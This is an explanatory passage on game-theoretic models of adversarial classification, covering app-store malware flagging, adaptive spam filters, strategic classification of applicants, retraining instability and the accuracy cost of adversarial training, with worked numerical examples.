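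As c_d, the attacker's loss when a malicious app is flagged, rises past 8, the share of legitimate apps flagged jumps from 5% to 80%. This happens because the payoffs give the store whatever a flagged attacker loses. If the store flagged all 1,000 apps at c_d = 8, its gain from the 200 malicious ones would equal its loss from false alarms. At c_d = 10, it would gain 2,000 units and lose only 1,600, so flagging every app is profitable even if it deters nobody. At c_d = 10, the store even ends up 56 units better off than if malicious apps did not exist.

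So c_d is both the developer's loss and the store's gain in this game, and the jump comes entirely from its role as the store's gain. The jump would be a sensible response if the store really gained 10 from each ban. But if c_d rose because the police had started to prosecute developers, the store would gain nothing extra and the last two columns would apply.

Assuming that the store gains nothing from a ban isolates the effect of deterrence. In a Nash equilibrium, the store then flags nothing, because the harm is already done and flagging only adds false alarms. But a store that can commit in advance, as in a Stackelberg game, should still flag. At c_d = 10, detection probabilities just above 0.1 and 0.2 for the two larger rewards lead attackers to choose a reward of 1. The store's total loss per 1,000 apps is then about 264, compared with 600 if it flags nothing. At c_d = 4, the same policy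 requires probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, and the loss is about 360. When deterrence is the only benefit of flagging, the store's loss always falls as c_d rises.

The loss can also differ between attacks. In one of Roussillon and Loiseau's test games, an attacker chooses an intensity from 0 to 100, gains that amount if undetected, and loses 30 times the last digit of the intensity if caught. The attacker therefore risks losing 270 at an intensity of 69 but nothing at 70. The defender can flag attacks of 69 about a fifth as often as attacks of 70.

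### Attackers who want different things

Most defenders face several attacker types at once. An intruder who wants to send spam from a stolen account behaves differently from one who wants to empty it. Roussillon and Loiseau model this as a Bayesian game, in which a player assigns a probability to each type another player might be. The defender believes that a share f_i of attackers are of type i. Each type has its own gain from an undetected attack v and its own loss from a detected one. At equilibrium, every type makes its best attack against the defence, and the defence is the best on average over the types.

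Let G_i be the expected utility that the defence leaves to type i. The formula for a single type gives the lowest detection probability that holds type i to G_i. But the defender cannot tell which type sent v, so one detection probability has to be high enough for all of them:

q(v) = the largest of 0 and [gain_i(v) − G_i] / [gain_i(v) + loss_i(v)] over all types i

A lower detection probability would let some attacker type earn more than its G_i, and a higher one would add false alarms without reducing any type's G_i. The defender's choice of the G_i, one number per type, therefore determines the whole defence. With three types and 20 yes-or-no features, three numbers determine the detection probabilities of about a million possible inputs.

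The defender chooses these numbers to minimise the expected loss per input:

loss = p × (sum over types of f_i × G_i) + (1 − p) × (sum over v of P(v | legitimate) × c_fa(v) × q(v))

The first term is what attackers take, and the second is the loss from false alarms, which may depend on v. Lowering any G_i reduces the first term and can increase the second. The function is convex and piecewise linear, so linear programming finds its minimum. Some combinations of the G_i cannot be achieved exactly, because a defence aimed at one type of attacker also affects the others, but Roussillon and Loiseau proved that the best combination is always achievable.

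Suppose that 100 of the 200 malicious apps belong to password thieves. They earn 3 from the first kind of app, which looks completely ordinary, 2 from the second and 1 from the third, the reverse of the advertising fraudsters. Every attacker still loses 4 when caught. To reduce the thieves' utility from 3 to 2, the store would have to flag a quarter of the first kind. It would save 100 but lose 280 by flagging 140 legitimate apps, so it leaves the thieves alone.

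The fraudsters benefit from being mixed with other attackers. Lowering the fraudsters' utility from 3 to 2 saves the store 100 and costs 40 in false alarms, so it is worthwhile. Lowering it from 2 to 1 saves another 100 but costs 120. When all 200 attackers were fraudsters, this second step saved 200, so the store took it. Now the store stops after the first step, with detection probabilities of 0, 0 and 1/4. It should return to the stricter defence only if fraudsters make up more than 60% of attackers.

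Roussillon and Loiseau observed both effects in a game with two types of attacker who want opposite things. When the types were equally common, the first type's attacks were more rewarding than when it was the only type. When the second type made up only 5% of attackers, the first type's attacks were almost as unrewarding as when it was alone. The second type did better throughout, because legitimate users often did what it wanted to do.

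Like the simpler game, this one ties the defender's payoff to the attacker's. Roussillon and Loiseau note that the defender's loss may also be a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain. If a bank loses two euros for every euro stolen, it can halve c_fa in the formula and proceed as before. The artefact described above can also occur here, because the defender still gains whatever a flagged attacker loses.

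### Fitting the defence to past data

The loss formula contains p, the shares f_i and the distribution of legitimate inputs, all of which the defender would normally have to estimate. Roussillon and Loiseau's training method avoids this by using a sample of labelled past inputs directly. Each legitimate input in the sample adds c_fa(v) × q(v) to the total loss, and each attack by type i adds G_i. The defender then looks for the values of G_i that minimise the total. For the original 1,000 apps with one attacker type, the total is 200 × G plus twice the sum of the detection probabilities of the 800 legitimate apps. This total is smallest at G = 1.

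The method uses only the number of past attacks from each type of attacker. It does not use the features of those attacks, because an adaptive attacker will choose the best attack available against the new defence, whatever past attacks looked like.

The method can also work with little data. Roussillon and Loiseau created random games with four attacker types and 19 yes-or-no features, which give 524,288 possible inputs. Training sets of only 100 examples produced near-optimal defences, but never an exactly optimal one. They proved that the chance of finding the exact optimum approaches 1 exponentially as the sample grows, but the rate depends on the game and may be very slow.

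They conclude that adaptive attackers make learning simpler, since their best responses are predictable, whereas the best classifier against non-adaptive attackers could have any shape. This is true only for a defender who already knows every type's gains and losses. The data reveal how common each type is, not what it wants, and the labels have to say which type made each attack. Fraud records rarely include the fraudster's motives. The sample must also contain attacks at their real frequency, so a training set enriched with attacks would give too strict a defence. (Roussillon and Loiseau have an online version too, which updates the G_i after each encounter.)

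Their card-fraud illustration applies this method to a single type. For a payment of amount A, the detection probability works out as 1 − G/A. If the false-alarm factor is the fraction of A that the bank loses by refusing an honest customer, minimising the loss leads to a simple condition:

share of legitimate payments larger than G = [p / (1 − p)] / false-alarm factor

The whole defence amounts to picking a percentile of customers' spending as the cut-off, G. In these data p is 0.00172, so about 29% of legitimate payments should be larger than G when the factor is 0.006, and about 2.3% when it is 0.074. These percentages correspond to the cut-offs of roughly €70 and €630 given earlier. If the factor were below about 0.0017, the bank should refuse every payment.

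A refused fraudster loses nothing in this illustration, so neither the artefact nor deterrence arises. If a refusal also cost the fraudster €100, perhaps because the bank blocked a stolen card, the bank could limit the fraudster's expected gain to the same €70 by flagging a €700 payment 79% of the time instead of 90%.

### The cost of altering an attack

The games above build the penalty for disguising an attack into its reward. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes it a separate term. The spam filter scores each email by a weighted sum of its features, which are mostly words. The defender chooses the weights first. The sender then sees the filter and alters the emails, balancing a lower score against a penalty that grows with the square of the change. A parameter ρ sets the weight of this penalty.

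In the simplest version the sender just wants the score to be as low as possible. Each email then moves directly against the filter's weights, and its score falls by

fall in score = (sum of squared weights) / ρ

Halving ρ, the attacker's penalty for altering a spam email, doubles the fall in the email's score. If the filter doubles all its weights, the scores double but the fall quadruples, so a filter that relies heavily on a few telltale words is easier to evade. The best filter allows for the expected fall by requiring a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate email. As ρ grows without limit, the extra margin shrinks to zero and the filter becomes an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible.

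In a more realistic version, the sender's loss levels off once an email passes the filter by a comfortable margin. With ρ = 4, the simulated sender added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18. With ρ = 1,024, it added fewer than one word per message and deleted fewer than one. The game also allows senders to alter legitimate emails, but these hardly changed in either case because legitimate senders' goals mostly match the filter's objective.

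### Is the attacker the defender's exact opposite?

Spammers want to make money, but many earlier models of adversarial learning assumed a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the filter loses. Such an attacker would rewrite legitimate newsletters so that the filter blocked them, although this earns a spammer nothing. It would also keep altering spam that was already certain to get through, to make the filter's error look worse.

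The assumption causes no problems in Dritsoula and colleagues' game, where the attacker cannot influence false alarms, but it matters in Brückner and Scheffer's games, where the adversary can also alter legitimate emails.

They tested this on four collections of real email, each with 75,000 to 170,000 messages. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest 4,000 messages and tested it on all later mail, which in some cases spanned several years. The spammers were real people who did not know about the game. The researchers split the later mail from each collection into 20 periods and compared the filters in each period by F-measure, which combines precision with the share of spam caught. The table gives the number of periods, out of 80, in which one filter was significantly better or worse than another.

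| Filter | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against an ordinary SVM | Against the zero-sum filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, sender's loss levels off | 57 better, 5 worse | 69 better, 6 worse | 48 better, 9 worse |
| Stackelberg, sender's loss is the score | 48 better, 6 worse | 54 better, 6 worse | 46 better, 17 worse |
| Nash | 72 better, 0 worse | 72 better, 0 worse | 57 better, 2 worse |
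| Zero-sum | 29 better, 0 worse | 50 better, 8 worse | – |

Even the zero-sum filter beat the ordinary ones, so a crude model of the spammer was better than none. Giving the spammer a more plausible motive improved the results further. The order of moves mattered less, as the best Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 periods and lost to it in 14. The game-based filters had little advantage on the one collection that covered only a few months, probably because spam had little time to change. Their advantage also shrank with more training data.

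F-measure combines both kinds of error, so these results do not establish that the zero-sum filter's extra errors were false alarms. The argument about false alarms is clearer in the app store example, with the store's gain from a detection fixed at 4. If the store pessimistically assumes that attackers lose 4 when detected (c_d = 4) when they would really lose 10, it flags 10% of legitimate apps, although 4% would be enough. Per 1,000 apps, that is 48 legitimate apps flagged unnecessarily.

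The opposite mistake illustrates the argument for pessimism. If the store assumes a loss of 10 and it is really 4, attackers take the top reward and expect 2.2 each instead of 1. A defence based on the zero-sum assumption limits the damage whatever the attacker wants, provided the model includes everything the attacker can do. A Nash defence in a general game has no such guarantee. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a defender may be unwise to use one unless attackers also play their part of the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and attackers know nothing about the filter they face. Otherwise both sides may do arbitrarily badly.

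The choice therefore depends on which errors would harm the defender most. An email provider has good reason to model the spammer's actual motive, because its customers will forgive some spam but not a contract lost to the filter. The guarantee is more useful where a single missed attack would be disastrous and few legitimate users are affected.

### When there is only one equilibrium

If a game has two equilibria, the designer of a spam filter may prepare for one while the spammer plays the other. In a zero-sum game this is harmless, since any equilibrium strategy gives the defender the same guarantee. In a general-sum game it can leave the defender much worse off. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) gave conditions in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that guarantee a single equilibrium when both sides move at the same time. Brückner and Scheffer (2009) had published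 such conditions in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof.

An equilibrium exists if both sides' losses are smooth and convex, their penalties for extreme choices curve upwards strongly enough, and their options are bounded. The two losses must also have the same curvature at every score for the equilibrium to be unique. This holds, for example, if the spammer's loss is the mirror image of the filter's loss on spam. The game need not be zero-sum, because the two sides can still weight emails differently.

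The other main condition concerns the penalties. If every email counts equally, it is enough that

λ × ρ > 1

where λ is the filter's penalty on large weights and ρ is again the spammer's cost of alteration. When spam is cheap to alter, the filter has to keep its weights small. With ρ = 1/4, for instance, λ has to be more than 4. (A further, technical condition holds automatically when the cost of altering one email does not depend on changes to the others.)

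The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran two different algorithms from random starting points. The algorithms always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the product was too small by a factor of up to four. With larger violations, some runs failed to settle or started to approach different equilibria.

A defender still has to find ρ, the parameter that describes the spammer, and this proved difficult. The researchers trained filters on the oldest 2,000 emails in each collection and tried to tune both penalties on the next 2,000. This worked for λ. Changing ρ had almost no effect on performance on those 2,000 emails, though it did affect performance on later mail. They eventually fixed ρ at 8 for one type of filter and 2 for the other.

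The resulting filters nevertheless did well on later mail. The Nash version of logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 of the 80 periods and worse in 5. It also beat a worst-case filter designed for spammers who delete up to 25 words per message, by 57 periods to 5. That worst-case filter lost to an ordinary SVM by 30 to 20, whereas a different worst-case filter in the 2011 experiments had beaten the SVM by 64 to 2. How well a worst-case defence works evidently depends on which changes it assumes the attacker can make, and the same issue arises with the perturbation budgets of adversarial training.

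Brückner and colleagues also measured how the filters perform when the spammer does not respond. On mail from a commercial provider, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 against unaltered spam and 0.912 against a simulated spammer playing the equilibrium. The Nash version scored 0.924 and 0.925 respectively. It therefore scored 0.033 lower than logistic regression when the spammer did not adapt and 0.013 higher when the spammer did, so it is better on average only if the equilibrium attack is at least two and a half times as likely as no change. On mailing-list email, the Nash version lost 0.003 and gained 0.018, so it is worth using even if the equilibrium attack is only about a sixth as likely as no change.

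## What changes when only some attackers adapt?

Many attacks come from scripts that do the same thing against every target, and the equilibrium defence does not exploit this predictability. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that the defender first identify the attackers who follow a consistent pattern, then play the game against the rest. Roussillon and Loiseau end their paper with a neater suggestion, to include attackers with a fixed strategy in the false-alarm cost and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

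### A discount on false alarms

A share 1 − p of all inputs is legitimate, a share p × s comes from adaptive attackers, and a share p × (1 − s) comes from non-adaptive ones. Suppose the defender flags every input that looks like v, which costs c_fa for each legitimate input and gains c_d for each attack. Legitimate users and non-adaptive attackers both send v with a fixed frequency, so the defender can combine them into a single number:

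net cost of flagging v = (1 − p) × c_fa × P(v | legitimate) − p × (1 − s) × c_d × P(v | non-adaptive)

Flagging an input that non-adaptive attackers' scripts often send therefore does less net harm, because some of the alarms are real and offset the false ones.

As before, the defender decides how much expected utility, G, to leave the adaptive attackers, and now minimises

p × s × G + (sum over v of net cost of flagging v × q(v))

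where q(v) is the detection probability. (The rewards that the non-adaptive attackers collect are a constant, which does not affect the choice.) If the net cost is positive, the defender flags v just often enough to hold adaptive attackers to G, so q(v) is again [R(v) − G] / c_d, or zero if that is negative. If the net cost is negative, the defender should always flag v, since this pays for itself even if no adaptive attacker ever uses v.

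When s = 1, the discount disappears and the game is the same as the original. When s = 0, only the sign of the net cost matters, which gives the likelihood-ratio rule for fixed attack distributions, with c_d in place of c_miss. In Roussillon and Loiseau's more general game, the discount uses the attacker's gain if undetected plus the loss if detected, because flagging an attack removes the gain and imposes the loss.

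### The app store with both kinds of attacker

The app store in the earlier example has 200 malicious apps and 800 legitimate ones. Rewards are 1, 2 and 3, c_d is 4 and c_fa is 2. Suppose the non-adaptive developers all show as many hidden advertisements as they can, for a reward of 3.

Flagging the 80 legitimate apps of the third kind loses the store 160 units of utility, while flagging the non-adaptive developers gains it 800 × (1 − s). The gain is larger than the loss if s is below 0.8, in which case the store should flag every app of the third kind. The complete solution has three bands.

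| Adaptive share s | Detection probability for rewards 1, 2, 3 | Adaptive attacker's expected utility | Legitimate apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0, 1/4, 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Below 0.4 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 10% |

The bands arise because legitimate apps can hide only a limited number of malicious ones. The 80 legitimate apps of the third kind can hide 40 malicious apps before it becomes worthwhile to flag every app of that kind. At s = 0.9, non-adaptive developers take 20 of those 40 places and adaptive developers take the other 20. At s = 0.8, non-adaptive developers take all 40.

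Below that, adaptive developers can get a reward of at most 2. Up to 80 malicious apps can hide among the 160 legitimate apps of the second kind. If s is below 0.4, there are fewer than 80 adaptive developers, so they can all hide there, and the store does best to let them get the reward of 2. An adaptive developer therefore does better when many of the other attackers don't adapt.

Non-adaptive attackers can also break the rule that a higher reward means a higher detection probability, so ranking inputs by what an attacker would gain is enough only if every attacker adapts. Suppose half the developers are non-adaptive, and all of these use the second kind of app. The best detection probabilities are then 0, 1 and 1/2, so the store detects apps with a moderate number of hidden advertisements more often than apps with a large number.

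### The price of a wrong guess

Each band has its own best defence, so the store does worse if it puts s in the wrong band. This table gives its total loss per 1,000 apps under each of the three defences, again with the non-adaptive developers using a reward of 3. A negative loss is a profit.

| Detection probabilities | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
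| 0, 1/4, 1 | 40 | 160 | 280 | 400 | 440 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −40 | 140 | 320 | 500 | 560 |

If every developer adapts but the store assumes none do, it loses 560 units instead of 360. If no developer adapts but the store assumes they all do, it loses 360 instead of making a profit of 40. In this example, overestimating attackers therefore leaves the store 400 units worse off, twice the 200 from underestimating them.

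The order of the two losses reverses if the non-adaptive developers use a different reward. Suppose they all use a reward of 2. A store that assumes nobody adapts then flags only the second kind of app, and adaptive developers move to a reward of 3. The store loses 560 units from this mistake, compared with 440 from treating non-adaptive developers as adaptive. If the non-adaptive developers use a reward of 1, the losses are 240 and 160 units respectively.

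The store's gain from each detection also matters. At 4 units each, the store loses a lot by missing easy detections. Suppose instead that it gains only 1, while developers still lose 4, and that it can commit to its defence in advance. With non-adaptive developers at a reward of 3, the store now loses only 100 units in missed detections if it wrongly assumes that everyone adapts, but still loses 200 from weaker deterrence if it wrongly assumes that nobody does. Which mistake is worse depends on what a detection is worth and where the non-adaptive attackers are.

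A store that doesn't know s can still sensibly choose the middle defence, which in the table is never more than 80 units worse than the best one for any value of s. The full equilibrium defence can be 400 units worse than the best, and the defence for non-adaptive attackers can be 200 units worse. The equilibrium defence has the smallest worst-case loss, but a defender may reasonably accept a slightly larger one to get a much better result against scripts.

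Past records may not help the store estimate s. If it has never flagged anything, adaptive developers will also have chosen a reward of 3, so the records contain 200 malicious apps of the third kind whatever the value of s. To estimate s, the store has to change its defence and see which developers switch to another kind of app.

### Applicants who adapt to a decision

Researchers have studied mixed populations more closely in strategic classification, which deals with applicants for loans, jobs or college places instead of attackers. The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a college used this in admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chances.

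The model is a Stackelberg game in which a decision-maker publishes a classifier and each applicant may then alter their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth a fixed amount to each applicant, so a rejected applicant makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, provided it costs less than that amount. The decision-maker wants to classify applicants correctly according to their original features.

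Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms for "separable" costs. In the simplest case, each set of features has a cost, and moving to a higher-cost set costs the difference, as with the books. The best classifier is then a threshold on that cost, raised to allow for how much applicants will inflate their features. For general costs, even finding an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

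They tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed a high cost for removing a web address from spam, since the message would lose its purpose, and a low cost for adding words. The true costs in the simulation differed from the assumed ones, and the researchers also varied the maximum cost that review writers would accept to game the classifier. Their method beat a linear SVM even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were far from the true ones. A hybrid of the two classifiers often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. But everyone in a given test had the same maximum, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only some people game the classifier.

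### Why retraining may never settle

Many organisations deal with gaming by retraining their classifier on recent data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a classifier "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable classifier, which they compare to an echo chamber, gives no reason to change it, although another classifier might do better once people had responded to it.

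*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that this stability is fragile. In its setting, each applicant has a single score, and a higher score means a higher chance of being qualified. Stable thresholds exist if all applicants follow the standard model or if none of them adapt. With any mixture of the two, however uneven, there is no stable threshold, and retraining moves the threshold back and forth forever.

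Their simulation of 100,000 people shows why. Half are qualified, with scores centred on 1, and half are unqualified, with scores centred on 0 and the same spread. If nobody games their score, the best threshold is 0.5. Suppose raising a score by one point costs exactly what acceptance is worth, and the current threshold is 1.

If everyone adapts, the threshold of 1 is stable. All applicants with true scores between 0 and 1 raise their recorded scores to exactly 1. Half of these applicants are qualified, so the decision-maker gains nothing by raising the threshold to exclude them. Lowering it slightly makes no difference either, because nobody has a recorded score just below 1.

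Suppose that 10% of applicants never change their scores. Some of them have scores between 0.5 and 1, and most of these are qualified. Retraining lowers the threshold to 0.5 to accept them, which seems to add no errors among adaptive applicants because they have left that range. But adaptive applicants with true scores as low as −0.5 can reach the new threshold, and most of those who gather there are unqualified. Retraining then moves the threshold just above this group, the group follows, and the threshold keeps rising in small steps until lowering it seems worthwhile again. With these costs, it climbs to about 0.98 before falling back to 0.5. It climbs to about 0.9 if half the applicants are non-adaptive, and to about 0.7 if 90% are.

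The same kind of chase occurred in the app store, where any fixed classifier gave one side a reason to change its strategy. Jagadeesan and colleagues relate stable classifiers to Nash equilibria in which neither side randomises. Their result does not rule out an equilibrium with randomised strategies, and the app store has one at every value of s.

Later work studies weaker kinds of stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms that minimise regret still achieve a form of stability, even when a single stable model does not exist or is too hard to compute. Regret is the gap between an algorithm's results and those of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

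*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies credit scoring when some applicants respond to the model and others do not, though the unresponsive group may change for other reasons. When that group drifted at random, retraining came closer to stability the faster the group's share of the data shrank. When the group did not change, the paper's bound improved as its share grew. Non-adaptive applicants can therefore help stability in this setting, whereas even a few of them destroyed it in the 2021 analysis. The likely reason is that the responsive applicants here shift their features smoothly as the model changes, so they do not cluster at a threshold.

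### Thresholds that are too strict

A decision-maker who anticipates gaming can skip retraining and choose the threshold that works best after people have responded. In the simulated population, with the same costs, that threshold is 1.5 under the standard model. Reaching it is then worthwhile for exactly those people with a true score of at least 0.5, so the decisions are as accurate as if nobody had gamed.

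This works only if everyone adapts. A typical qualified applicant has a score of 1 and is rejected unless they inflate it. Even if all qualified applicants do so, they spend on average more than half of what acceptance is worth, whereas at a threshold of 0.5 they would spend less than a tenth. This average cost to qualified applicants is called the social burden.

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They considered all models of a population in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth, and anyone accepted at one threshold would also be accepted at a lower one. Under mild further conditions, the standard model leads to the highest threshold in this class, and therefore the largest social burden. A lender that adopts it as a precaution may burden applicants more than necessary unless they are all expert gamers.

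### People who miss the target

The standard model also predicts that scores will pile up at the threshold, with a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that real data often look different. Lenders in the United States commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cut-off for the best loan rates, but the scores in a 2003 dataset formed a smooth curve. In a field experiment in Kenya, people could earn money if an app classified them as having a high income. Even when they knew the exact rule, their responses varied widely, though they tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded.

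Sharp jumps do occur when someone knows the rule and fully controls the score. In New York, the number of high-school exam results jumped at the pass mark because teachers raised scores that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. Students had the same incentive to pass as before, but could not control their scores so precisely.

The researchers therefore proposed a "noisy response" model, in which each applicant responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. Some aim too low and fail, and others go further than they need to. This spreads out the applicants who would otherwise cluster at the threshold and fills the gap below it. They proved that, whatever the share of non-adaptive applicants, there is then at least a locally stable classifier, meaning one that small adjustments cannot make perform better on the data it produces.

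In simulations, noise with a variance of 0.1 greatly reduced the swings in retraining. The best threshold and the social burden both fell as the noise or the share of non-adaptive applicants increased. As the noise approaches zero, the model becomes the standard one.

A decision-maker could estimate the noise by asking people what they think the rule is, without first deploying a bad classifier. But the guarantee is weak if the estimate is imprecise. With one feature, if the true variance is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.11, the bound allows the chosen classifier's error rate to be up to 32 percentage points above the best possible, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

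The size and direction of people's mistakes depend on the rule. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people to divide ten hours of preparation between parts of a college application, and showed them the exact weight an AI system gave each part. An optimal division was found by 21 of the 27 people who had two parts with similar weights, but by only 1 of the 24 who had four parts with unequal weights. People in the four-part group gave the most important part about four hours less than the optimal eight.

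Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can do worse when people are bad at gaming than when they are experts, because qualified applicants also make mistakes. This happens if bias causes more qualified than unqualified people to fall short of the threshold. It can happen even if the decision-maker knows about the bias and chooses the best classifier for it.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, distinguish two failures of the standard model: "over-defence", which is guarding against changes that people do not make and so rejecting those who deserve acceptance, and "under-defence", which is failing to guard against people who go further than a rational applicant would. Their classifier uses prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people fear losses more than they value equal gains, judge outcomes against a reference point and exaggerate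 small probabilities.

They tested both approaches on six datasets with simulated applicants, 20% of them rational and the rest biased. The new classifier was between 4 and 9 percentage points more accurate than one designed for rational applicants. When every applicant was rational, it was about 3 points less accurate on the Adult income dataset and within about 1 point on the others. The simulated biases come from the same psychology as the classifier, so the comparison favours it, just as the early spam experiment favoured a filter that was given its opponent's costs.

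### Attackers are not applicants

A qualified applicant who games the system is still qualified, so the college still wants them. Hardt and colleagues note that zero-sum models fit applicants badly because both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college. In the attack game, by contrast, only attackers adapt, and the defender wants to stop them all.

People who do not adapt therefore affect the two kinds of defence in opposite ways. If some applicants do not inflate their scores, a lender has reason to lower its threshold, because the strict one turns away qualified people. If some scripts keep sending the same attack, an app store has reason to flag that attack more often, because the alarms are more likely to be real. A lender that overestimates how many people adapt is too strict, while an app store that does the same may be too lenient with its most obvious offenders.

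The evidence on human error may not transfer either. Participants in a short online survey had one attempt at an unfamiliar task, whereas a fraudster may be able to test a defence thousands of times. Such a fraudster resembles the New York teachers more than their students. But the noisy model may be more realistic than the standard one when most attackers are amateurs.

Even the result about retraining can reverse. When applicants game a threshold, qualified and unqualified people both leave the range just below it, and the few who remain give the decision-maker a reason to lower it. In the app store, legitimate developers stay where they are. If all malicious developers adapt, no fixed classifier is stable at p = 0.2. But if fewer than 40% of them adapt and the rest always use the third kind of app, the store can flag every app of that kind and no others. The adaptive developers then move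 to the second kind, where they are too few to be worth flagging, so retraining does not change the classifier.

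## What does adversarial training assume about attackers?

The spammers and app developers in the earlier games weigh gains against losses and forgo attacks that are not worthwhile. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence in image recognition, assumes a much simpler attacker. It trains a neural network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to cause mistakes. The training objective implies a utility for the attacker, without anyone having to specify it.

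### The worst change within a budget

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing the network that does best against the worst such change:

minimise the average over inputs x of [the largest loss on x + δ, over all changes δ within a budget ε]

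The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The budget, ε, usually limits how much the attacker can change each colour value in the image. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

For each training image, an attack algorithm searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The network then learns from the altered image with its correct label, and the search starts again against the updated network.

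An ordinary network in these experiments labelled 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% correctly when the images were unaltered (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under the strongest attack (its attacked accuracy).

### The implied attacker

Read as an attacker model, the objective sets p = 1 because the attack algorithm alters every input, and s = 1 because each attack is the best response to the current network. The game is zero-sum because the attacker maximises the same quantity the defender minimises. The attacker faces no penalty for changes up to ε and cannot make larger ones, whereas in Brückner and Scheffer's spam game the penalty grows steadily with the size of the change.

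The assumption that every attacker adapts to the defence makes a large difference to measured accuracy. Under a seven-step attack, the adversarially trained network was 50.0% accurate when the attacker had full access to it, 64.2% when the attacker had to work from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the attack had been designed for an ordinary network. A defender who faced only this last kind of attack would lose little more than a percentage point of accuracy.

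Adversarial training also assumes that attackers keep their changes within a fixed limit, ε, which excludes attackers who don't mind a visibly odd image. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against changes larger than the limit used in training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply just past that limit.

Unlike spam filtering, image recognition has no malicious category, so it is less obvious which inputs an attacker would leave alone.

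### Mixing clean and attacked inputs

Many defenders train on a mixture instead:

training loss = (1 − w) × clean loss + w × attacked loss

If a share p of inputs is attacked and all errors are equally costly, this is the expected loss when w = p. If an error on an attacked input is c times as costly as one on a clean input, the matching weight is

w = p × c / (p × c + 1 − p)

For example, if p = 0.001 and c = 500, w is about 1/3. Pure adversarial training has w = 1, which is justified for a finite c only if every input is an attack.

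Researchers rarely choose w, the weight on the adversarial loss, by estimating p, the share of inputs that are attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an early study of adversarial training, used a mixed loss and kept the first weight it tried because it worked well enough. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used w = 0.5 to balance accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs. That weight is right if half of all inputs are attacks and all errors are equally bad, or if one input in a thousand is an attack and errors on attacks are 999 times as bad as other errors.

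Robustness doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. In the 2014 study, adversarial training on MNIST cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Because the adversarially trained network did better on both, it is the better choice whatever the value of p.

### Where the better choice switches

On harder tasks there is usually a price. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an attacked accuracy of 75.28%. The best ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Suppose it gets every attacked image wrong, which is close to the truth for ordinary networks. The expected accuracies are then

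ordinary: (1 − p) × 99.5

robust: (1 − p) × 93.6 + p × 75.28

The ordinary and robust networks are equally accurate when (1 − p) × 5.9 = p × 75.28, or p = 5.9/81.18, which is about 7.3%. Below that, the defender should use the ordinary network. At p = 0.01, the ordinary network gets 98.5% of inputs right and the robust one gets 93.4%. At p = 0.2, the ordinary network gets 79.6% right and the robust one gets 89.9%.

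The same calculation for the two 2017 networks gives a threshold of about 15% attacked inputs, above which the robust network is better. Weighting errors by their harm changes the threshold much more. If an error on an attacked image is 500 times as harmful as one on a clean image, today's robust network is better when at least one input in 6,400 is an attack.

### The TRADES penalty

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong anyway. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. At attack probability p, the expected error is therefore

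(1 − p) × natural error + p × (natural error + boundary error) = natural error + p × boundary error

In one of their examples, the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors when there is no attack, but an attacker can push any input into the next strip and cause an error. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. If errors count equally in both cases, the constant classifier is better when the probability of an attack, p, exceeds 1/2.

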